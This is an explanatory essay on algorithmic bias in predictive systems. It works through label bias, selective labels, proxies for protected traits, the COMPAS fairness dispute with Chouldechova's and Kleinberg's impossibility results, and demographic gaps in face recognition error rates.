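Legal scholars often trace discussion of biased records to *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), in the *California Law Review*. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarised its argument for the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may learn to reject them too, since the computer "necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth". Barocas and Selbst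 thought employers were much more likely to introduce this bias by accident than on purpose.

Accurate records can also be a doubtful guide. In 2018, women ran 5% of the companies in the Fortune 500. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts, but Google changed its results to show more women. No accuracy test can settle whether it should have, because the 5% figure was not an error. Before training a model, developers can compare the labels of different groups and find out how any difference arose.

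Circumstances may also change after training, a problem called distribution shift. Suppose the benefits office trains its model when 10% of claims are fraudulent, and 20% of fraudulent claimants but only 5% of honest ones have recently moved house. Of 1,000 claimants, 20 fraudulent and 45 honest ones have moved, so the model learns to give recent movers a 31% chance of fraud. The council then demolishes an estate and all its tenants have to move. Because they had to move whether or not their claims were honest, their fraud rate is still 10%, but the model scores them at 31%.

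A sudden rise in the number of movers would show up in the features immediately. Confirmation takes longer, because the office has to wait for outcomes and compare them with the scores in each group. It is safer to test the model beforehand on a place or year left out of the training data. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that models that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had relied on marks specific to particular hospitals. Such a model can do well in tests on images from the same hospitals and still fail on images from others.

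### Labels that measure the wrong thing

Suppose that 20% of the people released from prison commit another offence, in each of two neighbourhoods. The police catch 30% of the offenders in Northside and 60% in Southside, and never arrest anyone innocent. The developer cannot observe offences, so the label is arrest:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

The best possible model of arrests gives people in Northside a score of 6% and people in Southside 12%. Developers normally test a model on records they kept out of training, but those records also use arrests as the label. The table compares the arrest model with one that scores everyone at the true rate of 20%, using the average squared difference between score and outcome, where lower is better.

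| | Error measured against arrests | Error measured against offences |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on arrests (6% and 12%) | 0.081 | 0.173 |
| Model with the true rates (20% and 20%) | 0.094 | 0.160 |

The skewed model scores best when it is tested against arrests. Collecting more arrest records would only make the estimates of 6% and 12% more precise. To detect the error, the developer needs a measure of the outcome that did not come from the police, such as the health surveys that Lum and Isaac used to estimate drug use in Oakland. Label bias appears as a difference between groups on this measure among people with the same score.

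Suresh and Guttag give other examples. A diagnosis is a poor label for illness if doctors miss the illness more often in women. Medical spending is a poor label for need when some patients struggle to get care, as happened with a widely used American health algorithm. Random errors in a numerical label matter less, because they roughly cancel out. (Features are less forgiving, because even random error in a feature makes a regression underestimate its effect.)

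Labels that people assign by hand also depend on the labeling procedure. Paullada and colleagues describe an attempt to recreate ImageNet with its original method. The result varied greatly with how many annotators had to agree before a label counted.

When a label is biased, adding information can also make predictions worse, contrary to common belief. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that developers should leave out a feature if, given the other features, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They illustrate this with neighbourhoods and arrests, using a linear model that *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) also describes.

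A simplified version has a person's criminal behaviour u, which stays the same over time, and the intensity of policing in the neighbourhood, X. Earlier arrests are y₀ = u + X + e₀ and later arrests are y₁ = u + X + e₁, where e₀ and e₁ are chance. All four quantities are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best predictions from earlier arrests and neighbourhood are:

later arrests: ½y₀ + ½X

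behaviour: ½y₀ − ½X

The sign of the coefficient on X, the neighbourhood variable, flips because an earlier arrest is weaker evidence of offending where there are more police. A model trained on arrests therefore raises the score of people from heavily policed areas when it should lower it. If the developer removes X, the best formula for predicting arrests is ⅔y₀. Its average squared error against arrests is 1.67, compared with 1.50 for the fuller model, so by the usual test, removing X looks like a mistake. But when both models are measured against behaviour, the error is 1.00 without X and 1.50 with it.

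### Outcomes known only for some people

A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released that defendant. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes it as

Y = D × Y*

where Y* is what would happen after release, D is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if not, and Y is what the record contains. Lenders have the same problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. So do employers and fraud investigators.

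Suppose that 1,000 defendants look identical in the records, but half have family in court to support them, which the judge can see and the database omits. If released, 10% of those with support would reoffend, against 40% of those without. The judge releases 450 of the supported defendants and 50 of the others. Of these 500 people, 45 + 20 = 65 reoffend, so a model trained on their outcomes learns a rate of 13%, whereas the true rate for all 1,000 is 25%. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained this way estimates risk for people whom a human has already selected. If an analyst also counts the jailed defendants as people who did not reoffend, the estimate falls to 6.5%.

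The error can favor the group that judges treat harshly. If judges release only the safest members of a group, data on the people released make the whole group look safer than it is. A model can therefore be biased both against a group by its labels and in the group's favor by selection, so the net effect is hard to predict.

Researchers can detect the problem in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on this idea. Suppose a more lenient judge, with the same mix of defendants, releases all 500 with support and 400 without. Of these 900 people, 210 reoffend, or 23%. If the database held everything relevant, people with identical records would reoffend at the same rate under both judges. The rate instead rises from 13% to 23%, so the database is missing something relevant. Among the additional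 people released, 36% reoffend.

Another approach is to fill in the missing labels where many officials agree, assuming that a person they all reject would have had a bad outcome. This is reasonable if the officials share good judgement, but any prejudice they share will be carried into the labels.

Without some such assumption, the records can leave a wide range of possible rates. In the example, 500 outcomes are missing, so the true rate could be anything from 6.5% to 56.5%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives similar ranges for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers. It obtains exact answers only by assuming that the recorded features account for who was selected and that every type of person had some chance of selection. An agency can make both assumptions true by selecting a few cases at random, as DWP does with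 its control group for benefit advances, but courts could hardly use this method to decide whom to jail.

### What the training objective rewards

Good data and good labels still leave the developer with choices. Training usually minimises the average error over everyone:

average error = Σ (group's share of the records × group's error)

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the records and another makes up 5%. If a change to the formula cuts the large group's error by 1 percentage point and raises the small group's by 15, the average error falls by 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2 points, so training to minimise average error will favour the change. The developer can check whether this objective caused the small group's higher error by retraining with equal weight on each group. If the small group's error falls a lot and the large group's hardly rises, the objective was the cause.

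Compressing a model can also widen the gaps between groups. Developers often prune a finished model, removing parts of it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Removing a pattern that improves accuracy by 15 points for 5% of people lowers overall accuracy by 0.75 points, while removing one that improves it by 1 point for the other 95% lowers it by 0.95 points. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which pruning widened the gaps for under-represented groups because the smaller model kept mainly the most frequent features. Training that limits how much a model reveals about individual records had a similar effect. Overall accuracy may barely change, so developers have to compare each group's error before and after compression.

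A single formula can also be wrong for a group because the same measurement can indicate different risks in different groups. HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose diabetes, varies in complex ways with ethnicity and sex. As an extreme case, suppose that risk rises by one unit for each unit of some measurement in group A and falls by one unit in group B, and that the measurement has the same distribution in both. If 90% of the records come from group A, a single straight line fitted to all of them has a slope of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is nearly right for A but has the wrong sign for B. The resulting error within group B grows steadily as the measurement moves away from its average. With equal numbers from each group, the slope is zero, and the line can't use the measurement to predict risk in either group.

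Training a separate model for each group leaves each model with fewer records. When Chen and colleagues tried this, error rates rose for both groups.

Cost can affect which features a model uses. Barocas and Selbst observe that employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university because it is free to use, although it is a poor indicator of skill. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often, so employers overlook more of the good candidates from those groups. Better information exists but costs more, so someone has to decide whether equal accuracy across groups is worth the expense.

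Unequal information also makes the threshold matter more. Suppose that half of the applicants in each of two groups can do a job. In group A the features separate them fairly well, so half the applicants score 0.9 and half score 0.1. In group B the features don't help distinguish them, so everyone scores 0.5. Both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.6, the employer interviews half of group A and nobody from group B. If it lowers the threshold to 0.4, it still interviews half of group A but now interviews all of group B. Developers should calculate selection and error rates across the plausible range of thresholds, because results at a single threshold don't show this effect.

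### Rationing a scarce service by score

When a service is scarce, its capacity sets the threshold. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse what happens then, even if every score is right. Under strict ranking, an agency serves the highest category first and continues until it runs out. In the category where it runs out, each person's chance is

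(places − people in higher categories) / people in this category

If there are 100 places for 60 people in the top category and 80 in the next, everyone in the top category gets a place and each person in the next has a 50% chance. If 20 more people apply in the top category, that chance falls to 25%. No one in a lower category gets a place in either case.

Moon and Guha applied this to October 2024 counts of homeless people in a large North American city. They assumed that families had priority over single adults and that housing was available for 5% of the shelter population. Refugee claimants would then have a 5.5% chance of housing and others 4.4%, because a larger share of refugee claimants were in families. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it makes a refugee claimant 26% more likely to get housing. If the city instead reserved 70% of the places for families and 30% for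 single adults, this relative advantage would fall to 13%.

An official who looks at the difference in points will see a small gap, while an applicant may notice the ratio. Moon and Guha say the ratio can become "explosive" under scarcity, but that requires one group to be almost absent from the top categories. In their own example, the ratio levels off. A gap of this kind also doesn't prove that the ranking is unfair, because if families need housing more urgently, a group with more families should receive more of it.

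### Deleting a protected characteristic

Deleting race or sex from a model's features leaves its proxies behind. To see how much of a bias can survive, take 500 men and 500 women of equal ability. Their managers rated every man 6 and every woman 5, and 200 of the women went to women's colleges. A regression with both features gives

rating = 6 − 1 × (woman) + 0 × (women's college)

If the developer deletes sex, the best fit becomes

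rating = 5.625 − 0.625 × (women's college)

Attending a women's college had no effect of its own, but it now brings part of the penalty for being a woman. Women average 5.375 and men 5.625, so a quarter of the original gap remains, all of it due to lower scores for graduates of women's colleges. If the data held enough other clues to identify each person's sex, the whole gap would remain.

Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, uses the term "redundant encodings" for data that indirectly reveal traits such as race, and sees no obvious point at which such a correlation becomes worrying. The company Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. It dropped the feature because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept it.

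A simple check is to try to predict the deleted characteristic from the remaining features. Ferrara proposes a more direct check that calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision and tries to guess the person's group from those contributions. It can catch a model that penalises a group on one feature and favours it on another, so that the groups' totals match. Legitimate differences between groups will also produce a positive result, so a positive result is a reason to look closer.

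Removing a protected attribute such as sex can also hurt the people it was supposed to protect. Suppose that among defendants with a certain record, 30% of men and 20% of women reoffend, and that the data contain 800 such men and 200 such women. A model that doesn't use sex will estimate a 28% risk for all of them. If the court detains anyone above 25%, it will detain these women even though their true risk is 20%. Suresh and Guttag likewise warn against requiring medical predictions to exclude sex, which can affect what a symptom means.

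The argument for including sex as an input depends on what the label measures. If women and men offended at the same rate but the police arrested fewer women, a model that used sex to predict arrests would reproduce that difference in policing. A developer therefore needs to know what the recorded outcomes measure before using accuracy on them to decide whether to remove a characteristic.

### Is bias only a data problem?

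In 2020 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, started a heated argument by writing that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. Suresh and Guttag object that this treats data as fixed and ignores both the choices that produced them and the choices developers make afterwards. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with other US agencies, listed data as only one source of discrimination, alongside opaque models and designs based on wrong assumptions about how people would use the systems.

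Chen and colleagues make the best case for starting with the data. Some methods of equalising error rates randomise predictions, which they consider unethical when scoring how ill a patient is. Better data can help one group without the usual loss of accuracy. In their study of book reviews, they estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap in error. But they explicitly excluded biased labels from their analysis, and more records cannot correct those.

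LeCun's defenders could reply that a wrong label is also bad data, and that pruning would do less damage if every group had plenty of records. Suresh and Guttag partly agree, noting that more balanced sampling can reduce the harm from training choices. The threshold example is harder to blame on data, because group B's chance of an interview changed while the data and the scores stayed the same. Better features for group B would make the threshold matter less, but until someone collects them, who gets an interview depends on the threshold the employer chooses.

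## Why fairness measures conflict: the dispute over COMPAS

People can agree about a system's data, labels and threshold and still disagree about whether it treats two groups equally, because its errors can be counted in more than one way. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend about twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), replied that flagged defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates, which was also true of the same data.

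COMPAS bases its scores on more than 100 facts about a defendant, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the software labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a COMPAS questionnaire when they were booked into jail, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In nine states, judges received similar risk assessments when sentencing.

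In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared two people arrested in Broward for minor thefts. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery, had shoplifted tools and received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for another theft. Two cases prove little, so the argument depends on the statistics the journalists published with the article.

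### What ProPublica counted

The journalists, who worked for the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica, obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a check of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. For the error rates, they used 7,214 people and treated any medium or high score as a flag.

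| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

With this many people, chance cannot explain gaps of about 20 percentage points. Differences in criminal history explain only part of them. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that, among people who had not reoffended, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7.

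### The replies

Northpointe cited the last row of the table. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that the journalists reached a false conclusion because they chose statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and about 60% of flagged defendants of either race did. Reoffending rates were also similar at individual scores. Among people who scored 7, 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

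In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp criticized ProPublica's study on five grounds. They said that ProPublica tested the scales on defendants awaiting trial, although Northpointe designed them for people on probation or parole; combined three risk categories into two; treated a difference in average scores as proof of bias; ignored the accepted standards for test bias; and exaggerated weak results. They supported the last point with a good example. ProPublica treated a coefficient as meaningful although it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in a sample of over 10,000. But the error table does not depend on that coefficient, and the complaint about the sample applies at least as much to Broward County, which used these scales before trial.

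Flores and colleagues preferred standards that treat a test as biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups. They reanalysed data on 5,278 defendants and found rearrest rates of 29% for white and 35% for Black defendants rated low risk, 53% and 56% for those rated medium risk, and 73% and 75% for those rated high risk. They found no statistically significant difference by race in how scores related to rearrest. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well within each race. About 70% of the time, a randomly chosen defendant who was rearrested had a higher score than one who was not.

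They then counted only high scores as flags, which lowered the false positive rates to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio grew from about two to one to about three to one. The disparity therefore appears under either definition of a flag.

COMPAS did worse on sex than on race by the standard ProPublica's critics used, which was whether people with the same risk rating reoffended at similar rates across groups. ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women, so a judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

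*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in the data that neither side had noticed. ProPublica's records ended in April 2016, so it could not follow people scored after April 2014 for two full years. It dropped those who had not reoffended but kept those who had. Correcting this lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The mistake also changes the share of flagged people who reoffend, but it hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did.

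### Why the two sides could both be right

Chouldechova showed that an identity connects the numbers in ProPublica's table. For a group of N people with base rate p, let FPR be the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

The number of people who reoffend is pN, and the system flags pN(1 − FNR) of them correctly. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

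FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 65% and FNR is 35% in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of them) | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged (35% of all flags) | 175 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 35% | 23.3% |

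Suppose a flag is equally reliable in both groups, meaning that the same share of flagged people reoffend (the positive predictive value, or PPV), and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each (the false negative rate). If one group has a higher base rate of reoffending, its false positive rate must also be higher, because it has proportionally more flags and fewer people who do not reoffend. An engineer could equalise the false positive rates only by letting PPV or the false negative rate differ.

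In Broward, the difference in base rates explains part of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups, its false positive rate would have been 38% for Black defendants, compared with 23% for white defendants. The actual rate for Black defendants was 45%, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders. Some imbalance in error rates was therefore unavoidable if flags were to be equally reliable, but it did not have to be this particular one. Chouldechova calculated that equalising false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would have required COMPAS to miss around 70% of Black reoffenders.

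She also calculated how the imbalance would affect sentences if a court punished flagged people more. Among people who do not reoffend, the average gap between Black and white defendants' sentences equals the extra sentence for a flag multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants in this group would serve 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants. Among people who do reoffend, the gap would be 2.4 months.

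### The result for scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction z of the people who receive a score of z have the outcome.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
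- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

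p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

If x is 1 and y is 0, every score is correct and the equation holds for any base rate. With imperfect scores, only one base rate p satisfies the equation, so both groups must have that base rate.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions at once, but they don't guarantee it. The benefits office in the first section had equal base rates and very unequal error rates. When base rates are equal, a score that gives everybody the base rate meets all three conditions, but it is useless for telling people apart. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so a panel of judges who estimated each defendant's risk would face the same conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues took no position on which condition a court should give up.

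### Equalising the error rates

One response is to require equal error rates and accept that flags will be less reliable for one group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called this condition equalised odds. The prediction must be independent of group membership once the true outcome is known. For a system that flags people, the false positive rate must be the same across groups, and so must the false negative rate. A weaker version, equal opportunity, applies only to people with the favourable outcome. Among applicants who would repay a loan, for instance, each group must have the same chance of getting one.

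Hardt and colleagues argued that equalised odds rightly shifts the burden of uncertainty from the people being judged to the decision-maker. When a lender has poor information about one group, the harm usually falls on creditworthy people in that group, who are refused loans. Equalised odds requires the lender to lower its accuracy for everyone to the level it can manage for that group, which gives it a reason to collect better information. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds, but when base rates differ it fails demographic parity, which requires groups to be flagged or accepted at equal rates whatever people go on to do.

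The method adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model, using different thresholds for each group and, where necessary, some random choices. If a court had only the flags in the Broward table, it could equalise the odds by cancelling 15% of Black defendants' flags at random and flagging 19% of the unflagged white defendants at random. Both groups would then have false positive and false negative rates of about 38%. But 63% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 51% of flagged white defendants, so predictive parity would be lost. Separate cut-offs on the ten-point score would involve less randomness but would still hold defendants to different standards by race.

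Chouldechova thought that letting PPV differ might be the best option in at least some cases. If equal error rates matter because being flagged as high risk leads to punishment, the argument for them depends on how the scores are used. Some federal probation officers use risk scores to decide who gets help. If COMPAS were used this way, a person wrongly flagged would get help he did not need. White reoffenders would have the stronger complaint, because COMPAS failed to flag nearly half of them and they would miss out on help.

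### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked how a court could prevent the most violent crime for a given cost of detention. As in the first section, the relative harm of the two mistakes sets a threshold, and the court should apply the same one to every race. Equalising false positive rates would generally require different thresholds for different races. If the threshold were 20% for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, a white defendant with a 15% risk would be jailed and a Black defendant with the same risk would be released.

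"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" (2017) estimated how equalizing rates between Black and white defendants would affect violent crime. It used records of 3,377 Broward defendants and a risk model that did not include race. Each rule detained 30% of defendants. A single risk threshold detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. When false positive rates had to be equal, estimated violent crime among the people released was 7% higher than under the single threshold, and 14% of the detainees were people whom the single threshold would have released. When detention rates had to be equal, estimated violent crime was 9% higher. These estimates hold the number of detainees fixed and treat arrests as crimes. They also leave out alternatives that the researchers mention, such as supervising people outside jail.

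A year later, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) objected more generally that error rates are a poor test of discrimination. Suppose every person's true risk of reoffending is either 20% or 60%, and a court that knows each person's risk detains everyone at 60%. In one group of 1,000 people, half are at 60%. The court detains 200 of the 600 people who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 33%. In a second group of 1,000, only a fifth are at 60%, and the court detains 80 of the 720 who would not have reoffended, or 11%. The court has treated people of equal risk identically, and the rates differ because the groups contain different mixtures of risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It can arise even when the groups' base rates are equal, if one group has more people at very high and very low risk.

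Corbett-Davies and Goel do not think calibration proves a system fair either. Suppose that 20% of people reoffend in each of two groups, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. An official who wants to release all the white defendants can sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, and give every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the court detains only Black defendants. Banks did the same in redlining, when they judged minority applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored their income and credit history. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had designed a risk score this way, but carelessness can produce the same pattern. An auditor cannot detect it from scores and outcomes alone, and has to look at what information the model uses.

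The argument for a single threshold is strong if the risk estimates are good and each decision can be judged by its immediate harms and benefits, but it doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. By the formula in the first section, those ratios would put the threshold from 28% down to 6%.

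Race-specific thresholds are also hard to defend in American courts, which view explicit racial classifications by government with suspicion. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour using a protected characteristic when it makes the risk estimate more accurate. Wisconsin, for example, uses separate risk tools for women.

### Objections to the whole framework

All the analyses described so far use arrest as the measure of reoffending. According to figures that Chouldechova cites, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, so some of the people whom ProPublica counted as false positives probably did reoffend. If police also catch offenders of one race more often, as discussed in the previous section, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. This objection undermines both Northpointe's evidence of equal reliability and ProPublica's evidence of unequal errors,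 because both use the same arrests.

Corbett-Davies and Goel accept the problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less distorted. The disparity remains in COMPAS's separate score for violence, for which ProPublica found false positive rates of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white ones. Only about a fifth of the people this score flagged were arrested for a violent crime in the next two years.

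*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) identifies another gap in such records. A person on release may return to custody for breaking a rule, such as missing an appointment, before committing any new crime. Nobody can then know whether or when that person would have reoffended. If officers enforce the rules more strictly against one group, comparisons of reoffending between groups will also be inaccurate for this reason.

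Other critics think the argument about measures distracts from the decisions themselves. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) observes that each measure serves somebody's interests, and that both sides examined COMPAS in isolation from the bail and sentencing decisions it was supposed to inform. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) proposes "substantive" fairness, which starts from the social conditions and policies around a decision and asks whether an algorithm can improve them. The theorems matter little to a county that stops using scores to decide whom to jail. But they apply again if it uses scores to ration anything else, such as supervision or places in a drug programme, because it must again decide which errors to equalise.

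### How much room the theorems leave

The impossibility results rule out exact equality, but a court may accept approximate equality. In the example with base rates of 50% and 40%, if both groups have a false negative rate of 35% and a false positive rate of 30%, then 68% of flagged people reoffend in the first group and 59% in the second. If the false positive rates are 32.5% and 27.5% instead, those shares become 67% and 61%. A gap of about five points on each measure is much easier to accept than a gap of 20 points on one. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which allowing small violations was enough to satisfy several measures approximately, especially when the model was accurate. But Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction must be nearly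 perfect.

A court can also keep its scores calibrated and wait to equalise error rates until it turns the scores into decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) recounts how Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar worked out when scores that allow this exist. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so the reliability of the final flags will still differ between groups.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* goes further by dropping the assumption that base rates are fixed. If people change their behaviour in response to a decision rule, the rule changes the base rates, and its designer can choose a rule under which equal error rates and equal PPV both hold. The proof covers groups that differ substantially in their circumstances. The result may apply to lending, where applicants know that repaying improves their record. It is much more doubtful that many defendants would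 commit fewer crimes because of how a court uses an undisclosed formula.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that equalised odds also conflicts with flagging equal shares of each group when base rates differ. The share flagged is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate. With a false negative rate (FNR) of 35% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 30% in both groups, a system would flag 47.5% of the group with the 50% base rate and 44% of the group with the 40% base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. It also finds that the more base rates differ, the more fairness a designer must give up to keep the same predictive power.

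If no measure settles the matter, one could combine several. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) did this with the Broward data, weighting two measures of accuracy against equal opportunity. The paper reproduced ProPublica's disparity, yet COMPAS received its best overall rating when all the weight went to equal opportunity. Presumably COMPAS did even worse on the two accuracy measures, on the scales chosen. A combined rating makes the trade-offs explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.

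## Laboratory tests of face recognition

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute had to use arrests as a stand-in for reoffending. Laboratory tests of face recognition avoid this problem because the testers know who is in every photograph. In the main British test, published in December 2025, police software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. These figures apply to one setting of the software, and the government and police chiefs have refused to say which setting officers use.

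### How a face search works

A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes how face recognition works. The software finds the face in a photograph and converts its features into a set of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and calculates a similarity score. A threshold determines which scores count as a match. Each supplier has its own scale, so a threshold of 0.8 on one supplier's system is not equivalent to 0.8 on another's.

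In one-to-one matching, or verification, the software compares a face with a single stored photograph, as a phone does before it unlocks. In one-to-many matching, or identification, it compares the face with every photograph in a database. Police use this for retrospective face recognition, where the face comes from an earlier image, such as CCTV footage. The software returns a candidate list of the most similar faces. Unless a threshold sets a minimum similarity, it always returns somebody, even if the person in the footage is not in the database.

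One-to-many matching gives the software many more chances to make a mistake. If two strangers' photographs match with probability f, and the database holds N strangers, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the chance of a false positive in a single comparison is one in ten million, the chance of at least one in a search is 1.8% for a database of 180,000 photographs and 85% for one of 19 million. This calculation assumes that comparisons are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows why the false positive rate for searches of a small database may not hold for a large one.

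Testers report two rates for searches of a database of stored photographs. The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return someone anyway. A false positive may turn the person whose stored photograph comes up into a suspect.

### Gender Shades and the American tests

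In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female but does not identify people. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and graded each person's skin tone. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

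Buolamwini's study made the subject famous, but it tested classification and did not measure how often a search picks the wrong person. The products it tested are also long out of date. People often confuse classification with matching. For example, Privacy SOS, a civil-liberties website, presented a later study of matching as further evidence of the problem Buolamwini had found in classification.

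NIST published that later study in December 2019. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from law-enforcement agencies and the State Department. Eleven of the tests concerned verification and two identification, according to Privacy SOS, and NIST counted false positives and false negatives separately. False positives could differ between groups by a factor of ten or a hundred, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026). Axios' *Law enforcement's rising problem* (2019) reported high error rates in one-to-one matching for Asian, African American, Native American and Pacific Islander faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested that the training photographs were part of the cause.

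Error rates still differ greatly between groups in much better software. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists finding about the top-performing system of March 2025. The system's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Errors can be rare even when the ratio is this large. If the system wrongly matched the men once in ten million comparisons, it would wrongly match the women about once in 28,000. That rate could be harmless for unlocking a phone, but it would produce many false matches in a search of millions of photographs.

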